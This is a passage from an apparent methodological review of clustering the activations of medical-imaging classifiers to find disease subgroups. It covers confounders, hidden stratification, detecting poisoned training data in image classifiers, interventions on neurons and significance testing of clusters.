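Confounders that belong to the patient are harder to remove, because the same eye can't be photographed with only the patient's age changed. In *Clustering and disease subtyping in Neuroscience, toward better methodological adaptations*, Poulakis and Westman (2023) list age, sex, other illnesses, medication and geography among the features that can drive clusters of patients. They warn that age effects may persist after statistical adjustment, because age and disease can be related in complex ways. For example, if vessels thin slowly until 65 and quickly afterwards, subtracting a straight-line effect of age will leave the oldest patients looking unusual.

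Matching patients and controls does not solve this problem. LAVA's patients and controls have nearly the same average age, but the patients differ in age from one another, so one patient group could still be older than the next. Reducing the photographs to vessel maps does not help much either. *RED-Sphere* (2026) cites evidence that the vessels in retinal images, as well as pigmentation and brightness, reveal which population a person belongs to, so removing the colour does not remove all of that information. A vessel map can also make poor image quality look like anatomy, as with the blurred photographs mentioned earlier.

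Several images of one person can form their own small cluster. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested whether activations from five networks could link brain scans of the same person. They could, although none of the networks had been trained to recognise people and one had never been trained on medical images. With one network, the success rate was above 90% on both datasets.

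Tissue slides show a similar effect. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) measured the cosine similarity of activation vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In a network called TITAN, similarity was 0.67 higher for two slides from one patient than for slides from different hospitals, and 0.51 higher for slides from different patients at the same hospital. Part of the 0.51 difference may be biological, because slides with the same source code in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, also share a type of cancer.

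LAVA's 100 images come from 61 patients, so some of its lowest merges probably join two images of the same patient. That is harmless in itself, but any resampling has to draw whole patients instead of single images.

Photographs of left and right eyes are roughly mirror images, with the optic disc (where the vessels enter the eye) on opposite sides. If each position in a layer counts as a separate neuron, as it seems to in LAVA, many activations will differ together between left and right eyes, so the tree could separate the two. Mirroring all the left-eye photographs before recording the activations would largely prevent this.

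*Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models* (2026) deals with both problems by joining 512 numbers from each patient's left eye to 512 from the right, making one row per patient. Left eyes are then compared only with left eyes, and each patient counts only once. However, every patient needs a usable photograph of each eye. If LAVA has at most one image of each eye, 22 of its 61 patients have only one image.

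### Hidden stratification

A group unrelated to the biology of a disease can still be worth finding, because the classifier may work badly for the people in it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, named this problem in 2019. A class contains unlabelled sub-groups, and good average performance hides poor results in one of them.

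An existing network for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist who reviewed its errors found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected the treated patients, even though untreated patients most need a diagnosis.

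Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then checked whether clustering could find the problem without a radiologist. They applied k-means to the last activations before the output, one class at a time, and looked for two clusters with very different error rates. 84% of the pneumothorax cases in the low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. The method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, although the network was much better at recognising abnormal X-rays with hardware than abnormal X-rays in general. K-means may therefore not separate sub-groups even when the network's accuracy differs greatly between them.

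Sohoni and colleagues turned this kind of check into a training method, GEORGE, in 2020. After clustering each class, GEORGE trains a second classifier to minimize the highest cluster loss instead of the average loss. Ordinary k-means tended to miss small clusters, so GEORGE first chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, then splits those clusters further and keeps the new ones that seem genuine.

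In one skin-lesion dataset, 48% of the benign photographs contained a coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The classifier's AUROC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without the patched images, and 0.875 when the benign images were limited to lesions that had needed a biopsy. Although the training labels did not include biopsy history, clustering found a group of unpatched images in 70% of runs in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. This group reflects how hard a lesion is to judge by eye. That difficulty matters to a clinic, even though it does not define a type of lesion.

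The second classifier did not improve results on these difficult lesions, but it helped on other tasks. In separating land birds from water birds, it raised accuracy on the worst sub-group from 63.3% to 76.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. In recognising blond hair, where only 6% of the blond faces were male, it raised accuracy on the worst sub-group from 40.3% to 53.7%. Training with the true sub-group labels raised it to 89.3%.

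Much of that shortfall comes from the clusters. One contained 88% of the blond men, but only 14% of its members were blond men. A cluster can therefore be useful for retraining even if it doesn't closely match any real group. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered the activations of a large pre-trained image network, blond men made up 93% of the corresponding cluster, and accuracy on the worst sub-group rose to 87.3%. On the other datasets, clustering the activations of the task's own classifier gave better results.

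Later methods avoid some of the clustering and reduce the need for group labels. *Beyond Metadata* describes JTT, which concentrates on examples that are hard for a first model, and DFR, which retrains only the last layer. The paper also introduces CAPRA, a 2026 method that addresses a remaining problem, finding the relevant groups when hospital records lack the information that would define them.

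### Finding poisoned training data

Security researchers use the same kind of clustering to find deliberately planted confounders. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds mislabelled images with a small mark to the training data. These might be pictures of stop signs with a sticky note, labelled as speed limits. A network trained on this data learns to recognise normal signs correctly but to misread any stop sign with a note.

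Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the network gives poisoned and genuine images the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. They took the last hidden layer's activations for each class, reduced them to ten dimensions and used k-means to form two clusters. On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, this separated poisoned from genuine images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also found all the poisoned images in a set of traffic signs.

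In one experiment, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added poisoned images of 4, 5 and 6. The two clusters separated poisoned from genuine images with 99.9% accuracy, rather than splitting the class by digit. With only two clusters, the split follows the strongest difference, so a strong scanner effect could hide disease subtypes.

k-means also splits a clean class in two, so Chen and colleagues needed a way to tell whether a cluster was poisoned. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30. The silhouette was usually higher for poisoned classes, but in two of ten it was no higher than in some clean ones. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and then classify the images in it. Poisoned images went back to their true class. The same check might reveal misdiagnosed patients, but it would not reveal a group with a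 different camera, because those patients' labels are correct.

A recent retest shows how much depends on the rule for interpreting clusters. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, flagged the smaller cluster as poisoned only if it held at most 35% of its class. On small chest X-rays, this found more than 99% of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, it found 92% when 1% of all training images were poisoned, 96% at 5%, and none at 10%. If a class originally makes up a fraction $q$ of the data and the attacker adds poisoned images amounting to a fraction $p$, the poisoned share of that class becomes

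$$\frac{p}{q+p}$$

With $q = p = 0.1$, that is half the class, so the smaller cluster was probably too large for the rule, although Tamang did not inspect the clusters. In two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, the method flagged about 3% of the images. Tamang suggests that it may have picked up natural sub-groups within a class. A cluster's size cannot establish that an attack or a rare subtype caused it.

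### Contrasting patients with healthy people

Healthy people also differ in age, sex and scanner, so one remedy is to look for variation among patients that does not occur among controls. Deep UCSL, the method presented in *Automatic Discovery of Disease Subgroups by Contrasting with Healthy Controls* (Louiset, Duchesnay and colleagues, 2026), builds this idea into the training of a network.

They illustrate it with handwritten digits, treating 7 as the disease and all other digits as healthy. Some people write a 7 with a bar across the middle, and the aim is to separate these from plain 7s. But the most obvious difference among 7s is stroke thickness, which varies just as much in other digits. DeepCluster, a standard method that clusters only the 7s, groups them by thickness.

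Deep UCSL has an encoder, which turns each image into an activation vector, and two sets of outputs. One set contains a classifier for each of $K$ sub-groups, trained to separate that sub-group from healthy cases. The other estimates the probability that an image belongs to each sub-group. For an image $x$ with label $y$, training raises the right-hand side of

$$\log p(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(k)\,\log p(y\mid x,k)\;-\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q\,\Vert\,p(c\mid x)\big)$$

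Here $Q(k)$ is the current assignment of the image to sub-group $k$, and $p(c\mid x)$ contains the network's estimates of sub-group membership. The first term rewards correct diagnosis by the sub-group's classifier. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network's estimates equal the assignment and grows as the two differ more.

Training alternates between two steps:

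1. Hold the encoder fixed and cluster the patients' activation vectors with a version of k-means that favours groups of similar size. This gives each patient's $Q$. Every healthy case gets the same probability, $1/K$, for each sub-group.
2. Hold $Q$ fixed and update the encoder and both sets of outputs. Then cluster again.

After each round, the method matches the new clusters to the old ones, so that sub-group 1 does not suddenly become sub-group 2.

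The equal probabilities for healthy cases discourage the network from using shared variation. Suppose it assigns thick 7s to sub-group 1 and thin ones to sub-group 2. A thick 3 may then also look like a member of sub-group 1, with a probability of, say, 0.9. Its assigned probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, so the penalty is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$$

If the sub-groups depend on the bar instead, other digits give the network little basis for favoring either sub-group, and the penalty can fall to zero.

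This incentive does not guarantee that the network will ignore thickness. The network can tell 7s from other digits perfectly, so it could in principle respond to thickness only in 7s and still give every other digit equal probabilities. In practice, Deep UCSL mostly separated 7s with a bar from those without one, with a balanced accuracy of 92% on 400 test digits that the researchers had labelled by hand.

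They also tested it on medical images with known sub-groups, which they left out of the training labels. The comparison with an ordinary classifier is the most useful one here, because its activations were clustered after training, as in LAVA. The numbers are balanced accuracy in recovering the sub-groups, and the last column is for a network trained directly on the sub-group labels:

| Sub-groups to recover | Chance | Ordinary classifier, then k-means | Deep UCSL | Trained on the sub-groups |
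|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7s with and without a bar | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.92 | – |
| Viral and bacterial pneumonia (chest X-rays) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder (brain scans) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Three retinal diseases (cross-section scans) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Five eye diseases (retinal photographs) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The third column shows poor results for clustering an ordinary classifier's activations. In the cross-section scans, the classifier separated healthy from diseased eyes with 99.6% accuracy, but its clusters barely reflected which of three quite different diseases an eye had. These results come from one way of clustering the activations, so other layers or algorithms might do better.

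It is less clear how much of Deep UCSL's advantage comes from the contrast with healthy people. On pneumonia, DeepCluster reached 0.81 using only patients. On the cross-section scans, a method that trains on the diagnosis but does not treat healthy cases in this way reached 0.62, almost the same as Deep UCSL. Deep UCSL fell to 0.35 on those scans without the pressure towards groups of similar size. That pressure suits test data with balanced groups, but it could hide a rare subtype. The researchers also set the number of sub-groups in advance.

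In the brain-scan training data, the schizophrenia patients came from one collection and the bipolar patients from another, so separating the collections would also have separated the diagnoses. The test patients came from a third collection with different sites, so site differences alone are unlikely to explain the score of 0.59, but that score is only slightly better than chance.

Contrasting patients with controls removes a confounder only if the controls vary in the same way. Healthy people do not have chest drains, so a drain would look like part of the disease, and so would the effects of a drug that only patients take. In LAVA, a history of stroke was five times as common among patients as among controls, so the contrast might not remove its effects. Conversely, if Alzheimer's thins retinal vessels in the same way as normal ageing, but more severely, the method might discard the thinning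 along with the effects of age and miss the disease stages.

Deep UCSL trains a new network whose activations depend on the search for sub-groups, so its clusters do not show how an existing classifier processes patients. One could apply the same idea to an existing classifier without retraining it, by drawing a line between the centres of two patient clusters and measuring where healthy people fall along it. If they are as spread out as the patients, the split probably reflects something that varies in healthy people too, such as age or camera.

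## What the groups show about how the network decides

If an existing classifier's activations put patients into two groups, it is tempting to conclude that the network recognises the disease in two ways. That conclusion bundles together three claims, each needing different evidence. Take one group of patients with dense retinal vessels and another with sparse ones:

- The activations differ between the groups. Clustering shows this directly.
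- The network has encoded vessel density, meaning that one can work out the density from the activations. To establish this, one needs measurements of density as well as the clusters.
- The network uses vessel density, meaning that its prediction depends on it. Clustering cannot establish this, because it only observes activations. One has to change something and see whether the prediction changes.

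### Encoded but not used

The usual way to test whether a trained network encodes a property is to freeze the network, replace its output layer, and train only the new layer to predict the property. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) did this in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, using a network trained to detect 14 conditions. The new layer identified White, Asian and Black patients with AUROCs of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.78, so the network seemed to have learned to recognise race.

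But a network trained only on ordinary photographs did just as well (0.77, 0.79 and 0.78), and even a network with random weights reached 0.70, 0.75 and 0.67. A successful test therefore shows that the information reaches the last hidden layer, but not that training for the diagnosis put it there or that the diagnosis depends on it.

Glocker and colleagues explain that two tasks can share neurons and still be unrelated. Suppose a disease score is the sum of two neurons' activations, while the difference between them indicates the patient's sex. Both tasks use both neurons, but raising one activation by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the apparent sex and not the disease score.

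Something similar seems to have happened in a second network, which the researchers trained to predict disease, sex and race together. Sex dominated the first principal component of its activations, and disease dominated the second. The network still detected disease about as well as the one trained on disease alone, which suggests that sex and race contributed little to the diagnosis. Clustering these activations could easily have separated men from women, and an analyst might have mistaken these groups for two ways of recognising disease. The researchers found no strong evidence that their disease networks used race, but some statistical tests linked race to the outputs, so they could not rule out a weak effect.

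Retinal networks encode such properties too. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that the last hidden layers of networks for chest, eye and skin disease all contain information about age, sex and race. *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information* (2025) examines several depths of a network that detects severe thickening of the heart muscle on chest X-rays. It estimates the mutual information between the activations and age, sex and heart measurements that the network never received. Both studies test for encoding, and differences in vessel density or memory scores between LAVA's groups are also evidence of encoding at most.

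### Used but invisible to clustering

A network can also rely on a property that produces no visible groups. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network got both right on every new example, but in its last hidden layer the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for about 5%. The leading principal components showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one.

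Ward linkage would miss the hard property too, because splitting the examples by the easy property would remove more than half of the total sum of squares, while splitting them by the hard one would remove about a twentieth. In a retinal network, the easy property might be overall vessel density and the hard one a subtle branching pattern.

The size of a difference also depends on the order in which the network learned the properties. When it learned the hard property first, the gap between the hard and easy properties narrowed. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, many other methods of analysing activations also favour high-variance properties. So a high merge in a dendrogram is a poor guide to how much a difference matters for the prediction.

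### NeuCEPT's account of a mechanism

LAVA's method grew out of NeuCEPT, which tried to use clusters to identify what the network uses to decide. Vu and colleagues call the hidden variable that represents the mechanism $C$. In the goldfish example, one value of $C$ might correspond to a single fish and another to a shoal.

Vu and colleagues set two conditions. The first, "explainability power", requires the activations of the chosen neurons to determine $C$, or at least remove most of the uncertainty about it. The second, "non-redundancy", requires the network to use $C$ to produce the prediction in question. They point out that clustering the raw pixels of handwritten digits, before any network has processed them, can produce groups that match the digits. A network may also learn a pattern and use it only for other classes. Telling inputs apart by their activations therefore does not reveal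 a mechanism.

They address this by clustering only critical neurons, chosen for their information about the output. This makes sense because a neuron with no effect on the output adds no information about it once we know the rest of its layer, so an exact selection would leave that neuron out. But in practice the selection is approximate and includes some neurons it shouldn't. Differences in several neurons can also cancel and leave the output unchanged, as with the new camera in the earlier example.

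LAVA lacks even this partial protection because it selects neurons by how well they predict the recorded diagnosis rather than the network's output. A neuron could predict the diagnosis well without affecting that output.

The hidden variable is also an assumption. Vu and colleagues choose the number of mechanisms in advance, and the clustering returns that many even if the network has no separate mechanisms. For example, a network might use the same two signs of disease in every patient, in proportions that vary smoothly.

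### A test with planted answers

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of an ordinary network, so Vu and colleagues tried to create networks with known ones. They trained a small network, LeNet, to recognise the ten handwritten digits in MNIST. They then transferred its weights to a second network and trained that one to classify digits only as even or odd. For comparison, they trained another network on the even-odd task from scratch. They did the same with a VGG network and CIFAR-10, going from ten classes to "animal" or "object".

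The pre-trained network should still process 2s, 4s and 8s differently, they reasoned, and the other network should not. They clustered the images of one broad class and scored the clusters by conditional entropy:

$$H(Y\mid C)=\sum_{c,y}p(y,c)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(y\mid c)}$$

Here $c$ is a cluster and $y$ is the original fine label, such as "4". The score measures how much uncertainty about the digit remains once we know the cluster. With five equally common even digits, it is 2.32 bits if the clusters are unrelated to the digits and 0 if every cluster contains a single digit.

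For the even digits, NeuCEPT's neurons gave their lowest entropy with five clusters, the expected number. The VGG results were similar, but the best number of clusters was less clear. At the same number of clusters, entropy was consistently lower for the pre-trained networks than for those trained from scratch. Neurons chosen by four standard explanation methods did not always show this difference. Comparing networks at the same number of clusters is more informative than finding the number with the lowest entropy, because cutting a tree into more clusters can never raise the conditional entropy.

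Pre-training on fine labels gives a network information about the finer classes, but it doesn't ensure that the network uses that information to decide. In the CIFAR-10 test, Vu and colleagues froze the pre-trained network up to the sixth of its nine convolutional layers to preserve what it had learned. The later layers therefore still receive whatever the frozen layers extract about cats and dogs. But the network doesn't have to use that distinction, because paws and wheels are enough to separate animals from vehicles.

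The digit test has the opposite problem. Even digits share no obvious shape, so a network trained only on even and odd may also have to recognise several digits separately. This is plausible because when Yang and colleagues merged airplanes and dogs into one class, the two stayed apart in a ResNet. The network trained from scratch may therefore contain the mechanisms it is supposed to lack, in a weaker or less tidy form. In both tests, researchers know what the first round of training taught the network, but they still have to guess how it uses what it learned.

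Vu and colleagues did intervene on their networks in separate experiments. They added random noise to a layer's neurons but largely protected the ones a given method had selected, then measured accuracy. In most of these experiments, accuracy stayed higher when they protected NeuCEPT's neurons than when they protected those chosen by other methods. This is evidence that the selected neurons matter for the predictions, but the experiments didn't involve the clusters, so they don't show whether the differences between clusters matter. LAVA's random-weights check doesn't show this either.

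### Unreliable pneumonia predictions

The NeuCEPT paper examines CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Of the network's 1,035 pneumonia predictions, 60.6% were correct. Vu and colleagues found one cluster of 180 predictions that were 91.3% correct and another of 150 that were only 36.7% correct. Heat maps suggested that when the network was wrong, it generally relied on areas outside the lungs, near the edge of the image. Vu and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found a CheXNet model relying on a metal token that one hospital placed on its scans.

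A gap of 55 percentage points is far too large to be noise in groups of this size, even after accounting for the fact that the best and worst clusters were chosen for the comparison. Whatever explains the gap, a hospital could use it to send one kind of prediction for a second reading.

The clusters are weaker evidence of two mechanisms. The unreliable cluster might contain borderline X-rays, in which the network detects the same signs but only faintly. Comparing the two clusters' output scores would help, since borderline cases should score lower. A more direct test would be to cover the edges of the images. If the unreliable predictions depend on something there, many of them should disappear, while most of the reliable ones should remain.

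### Silencing and swapping neurons

The invented network introduced at the start shows what such interventions can reveal. Its score is half of neuron 1's activation, plus all of neuron 2's, plus half of neuron 3's, and a score above 1 means "patient". Patient A has activations of 2.0, 0.1 and 1.9, and patient C has 0.1, 2.2 and 0.0.

| Intervention | Patient A's score | Patient C's score |
|---|---|---|
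| None | 2.05 | 2.25 |
| Set neuron 2 to zero | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| Set neurons 1 and 3 to zero | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| Swap neuron 2 between the patients | 4.15 | 0.15 |
| Swap all three neurons | 2.25 | 2.05 |

Silencing neuron 2 reverses the prediction for C and hardly affects A, while silencing neurons 1 and 3 reverses the prediction for A and hardly affects C. If whole groups of patients behaved like this, it would be strong evidence that the network reaches the same diagnosis in two different ways. Clustering would separate the groups just as well if they differed only on a fourth neuron that the output does not depend on, but silencing that neuron would not change any predictions.

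Swapping all the neuron activations between two patients is uninformative, because both already have the label "patient" and each gets the other's score. A useful swap exchanges the activations of only some neurons.

Silencing a neuron can make a property such as the camera seem to matter a great deal even when it has no effect on the diagnosis. In the earlier example, a new camera raised neuron 2 by 1 and lowered the other two by 1, which left the score unchanged. Patient A photographed with the new camera has activations of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 and still scores 2.05. If we silence neuron 2, the score falls to 1.95 with the old camera but to 0.95, below the threshold, with the new one.

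The silencing result correctly shows that the new camera makes the score depend more on neuron 2. To find out whether the camera affects the diagnosis, we should instead shift the activations by the whole difference between the cameras, which changes the score by −0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 0. In the last hidden layer, we can calculate this change from the outgoing weights. For an earlier layer, we have to run the rest of the network on the shifted activations, because later neurons may not respond in proportion to the shift.

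In a real network, an activation of zero may be so unusual for a neuron that the rest of the network behaves strangely, so replacing it with the neuron's average is often safer. The effect also needs to be compared with the effect of silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

If silencing neurons has no effect, that result is also hard to interpret. LAVA keeps only 20 neurons from each layer, and many of the others probably carry nearly the same information. Silencing the 20 could therefore leave the prediction unchanged even if the network relies heavily on what they represent. Because LAVA's columns come from five networks, researchers would have to repeat the experiment in each.

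### Editing the image

Editing the image doesn't require choosing neurons, and it tests a property that a doctor can name. For a group with sparse vessels, one could draw extra thin vessels into the maps, run the edited maps through the network, and record the new activations and score.

| | The score changes | The score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The activations move to the dense-vessel group | The network uses a property that separates the groups | The network encodes the property but shows no sign of using it |
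| The activations stay in the sparse-vessel group | The network uses the property, but something else separates the groups | The property explains neither the groups nor the prediction |

The score shows an edit's effect better than the predicted label does, because a confident prediction can weaken considerably without crossing the threshold. An edit can also change more than intended. For example, hand-drawn vessels may have unnaturally sharp ends that the network could respond to. A control edit, such as moving existing vessels without adding any, would help detect this.

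Occlusion is a cruder edit that needs no medical knowledge. One covers a small patch of the image with grey, notes how far the score falls, and repeats this across the whole image. Thunold, Riegler and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Diagnostic Framework Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Clustering*, calculate the importance of pixel $j$ as

$$Y_j=\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{i\in J}\big(f(I)-f(I_i)\big)$$

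where $f(I)$ is the score for the original image, $I_i$ is the image with patch $i$ covered, and $J$ is the set of patches that include the pixel. Occlusion suits compact signs of disease, such as a growth in the bowel. It would probably miss general thinning of the retinal vessels, because covering any one patch leaves the same thinning visible everywhere else.

### Clustering explanations instead of activations

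Another approach is to cluster explanations like these maps. Each patient's row then lists how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction, so anything the classifier doesn't use should have little effect on the clusters.

Schulz, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring disease subtypes from clusters in explanation space*, tested this on four datasets with known classes. They merged the classes into two broad labels and trained a classifier on those. For the explanations they used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features according to what each contributes. They then applied hierarchical clustering to the raw features and to the explanations. The table gives the agreement with the hidden classes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

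| Data | Hidden classes | Raw features | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | Clusters placed at the corners of a cube-like shape | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Photographs of clothing | Types of garment | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Brain scans | Age quarters | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Gene activity in tumours | Immune types of cancer | 0.10 | 0.68 |

The tumour result is impressive because gene activity has tens of thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to any one distinction. The brain scans are closer to the problem of disease stages, because age is continuous. The brain-scan classifier had to separate the youngest and oldest quarters, combined into one class, from the two middle quarters. Even with a hidden difference as large as that between the youngest and the oldest, agreement reached only 0.15.

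Schulz and colleagues used a random forest classifier, which combines many decision trees and has no neurons. They show that explanations can work better than raw data, but they could not compare explanations with neuron activations.

Explanations of a network's output can miss disease subtypes, because two subtypes may differ in ways that have no bearing on whether the person is ill, and a good explanation leaves those differences out. In the blood-cell study by Huang and colleagues, for example, explanations might have lost the order of stages found in the activations. Activations are better for finding differences that the network has encoded, though explanations are better for identifying features it may use to decide.

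In the toy network, multiplying each activation by its outgoing weight gives its contribution to the score. This removes neurons with a weight of zero, as it should, but it doesn't remove every irrelevant difference. The new camera still changes the three contributions by −0.5, +1 and −0.5. These changes cancel in the score, but clustering the contributions could still separate patients by camera.

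Thunold and colleagues combine the two approaches. They multiply each image by its occlusion map, which darkens everything that did not support the diagnosis, and run the result through an image network. They then compress the activations of its next-to-last layer and cluster them with k-means. In one test, they used 10,000 real images from bowel and stomach examinations as the healthy class and made the diseased class by adding either a yellow rectangle or a blue ellipse to a copy of each.

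This is a more convincing way than pre-training to build in a known answer about which features the network uses. The shapes are the only systematic difference between the classes, so a network that classifies new images perfectly, as this one did, must be using them. The clusters matched the two shapes almost perfectly. In a second test, half the diseased images showed real polyps and half had blue ellipses. The Rand index, the share of image pairs that the clustering correctly puts together or keeps apart, was 0.92 with a general-purpose network and 1 with the trained classifier, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance.

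These are easy cases, however, because blue ellipses look nothing like yellow rectangles and, although they resemble polyps in size and shape, they differ from them in colour. The clusters also do not prove that the network uses two mechanisms. It might use a single mechanism to detect any patch of flat colour, and the two shapes would still form separate clusters because their colours remain visible in the weighted images.

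The dementia study by Singh and colleagues, which applied Ward linkage to relevance maps and brain measurements, gives a more realistic picture. They scored the clusters from several sets of features by V-measure, which is 1 when clusters and diagnoses match perfectly. The score was 0.39 for relevance alone, 0.32 for brain volumes and cortical thickness, and 0.43 for all three together.

The score of 0.43 measures how well the clusters separated people with Alzheimer's from healthy people, not how well they recovered sub-groups within the disease. The network had trained on the diagnoses, and the researchers selected features by their mutual information with the diagnosis in the same data, so the clusters were bound to agree with the diagnoses to some extent. Of the 81 selected features, 62 were measurements of the brain and only 19 came from the network. Adding anatomy made the groups easier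 to interpret medically but less informative about the network. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not capture the network's whole decision process.

Groups of explanations also depend on the method used to produce them. Teghipco, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct brain morphometry patterns revealed by deep learning*, trained a network on brain scans of 231 stroke survivors to recognise severe aphasia, a loss of language ability. They explained its predictions with Grad-CAM++, which uses the network's gradients to mark important regions. Clustering these maps separately for each predicted class gave seven groups of patients predicted to have severe aphasia and six groups of patients predicted not to have it. The groups did not differ significantly in the size of the stroke damage, so the clustering did not simply sort patients by that size.

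A version of SHAP, applied to the same network, produced very different maps from Grad-CAM++. The average similarity between the two methods' maps was −0.37, on a measure where identical maps score 1. The SHAP maps were much closer to those of a different, simpler classifier (0.58). SHAP mainly highlighted the area of the stroke, while Grad-CAM++ also marked regions on the opposite side of the brain.

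Teghipco and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM++ picks up spatial patterns that SHAP misses, and a second classifier did predict severity better from the Grad-CAM++ maps. But the maps come from the network's predictions, so the second classifier may have partly recovered those predictions. A better way to decide between the two methods would be to alter the marked regions on the opposite side of the brain and run the scans through the network again.

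## Checking that the groups are real, repeatable and fairly tested

The same patients can fall into different groups depending on the explanation method, layer, settings or clustering algorithm. An analyst should therefore run a series of checks before interpreting any one set of groups. The order matters because failing an early check usually makes the later ones pointless. For example, there is little reason to compare survival between two groups if they are just the two halves of a continuous range.

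### One smooth cloud or several groups

Ward linkage finds clusters in any data, so we need to know how strongly patients would cluster if they had no groups. A null simulation estimates this using artificial data, as the gap statistic does. The analyst generates many datasets from one smooth cloud of points and clusters each in the same way as the real data. The p-value is the share of these datasets that cluster at least as strongly as the real data.

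A widely used version is SigClust, which Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, adapted to dendrograms. It measures the strength of a split by the cluster index:

$$\mathrm{CI} = \frac{\mathrm{SS}_1+\mathrm{SS}_2}{\mathrm{TSS}}$$

The index is the sum of squares within the two clusters divided by the total sum of squares for all patients (TSS), so tighter clusters give a lower index. The artificial data come from a Gaussian distribution, a many-dimensional bell curve, with the same spread as the real data.

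With 700 neurons, fully describing that spread takes 245,350 numbers, far too many to estimate from 100 patients. But rotating the data does not change the index, so 700 numbers are enough, one for each principal direction. SigClust reduces the number further by assuming that all but a few directions contain only background noise of equal size.

The version for dendrograms starts at the top of the tree. At each merge, it takes only the patients below that point, simulates Gaussian data to match them, and builds a new tree from each artificial dataset. It moves down a branch only if the split above was significant. The threshold also becomes stricter for smaller branches:

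$$\alpha_j = \alpha\,\frac{N_j-1}{N-1}$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of patients below merge $j$ and $N$ is the total. With 100 patients and $\alpha = 0.05$, a branch of 40 patients needs a p-value of about 0.02 or less. This keeps the chance of any false split in the whole tree at 5%.

Kimes and colleagues tried the method on gene activity data from 300 tumours, 100 from each of three cancers. Ward linkage grouped all but nine tumours with others of the same cancer type. The two splits that separated the cancers were statistically significant, and no split within a cancer was. In 600 artificial datasets without groups, the method produced no false positives, although about 30 would be expected at a 5% threshold. The method is therefore stricter than the threshold implies and may miss weak groups.

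A significant result means that the patients do not form a single Gaussian cloud, but it does not show that they form groups. The cluster index is about 0.36 when we cut a bell curve in half and 0.25 when we cut an evenly spread range in half, even though that range has no gap. With 100 patients, the index for a bell curve varies by only about 0.03 from sample to sample, so the test would usually reject a single Gaussian cloud for patients spread evenly from mild to severe.

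Neuron activations have a similar problem, because VGG-16 replaces negative totals with zero. If a neuron's totals follow a bell curve centred on zero, half the patients get an activation of exactly zero, and the best split again has an index of about 0.25. The effect partly averages out over many independent neurons, but not if the same patients have zeros on most of them. One remedy is to simulate the totals and then set the negative ones to zero, so that the artificial data also contain many exact zeros.

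*Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) replaces the Gaussian with a distribution that only needs a single peak. This seems better suited to disease stages, because a continuum can have one peak without following a bell curve. The paper tests the method on clusters that Ward linkage found in artificial data without groups. It uses Ward because single linkage, which merges the clusters with the closest pair of members, found no false clusters in those data.

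The cluster index can also miss a rare subtype. If 5 of 100 patients lie 3 standard deviations from the rest along one line, separating them gives an index of 0.70. This is much worse than the 0.36 from cutting an ordinary bell curve in half, so the test would not detect the subtype. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows this weakness in kidney cancer data, where the usual SigClust test could not confirm a split between outlying cases and the rest.

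In a study like LAVA, the test should include only the patients, because the chosen neurons already separate them from controls. Each person should contribute only one row.

### Whether the same groups return

If the patients seem to form more than one cloud, the next step is to repeat the analysis with small changes and compare the resulting groups. We can compare two versions of a single group by applying the Jaccard index, used earlier for sets of neurons, to the patients in each version.

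To compare two complete groupings, we can use the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index is the share of patient pairs that both groupings treat alike, by putting them either together or apart. Even unrelated groupings agree on many pairs, so the adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

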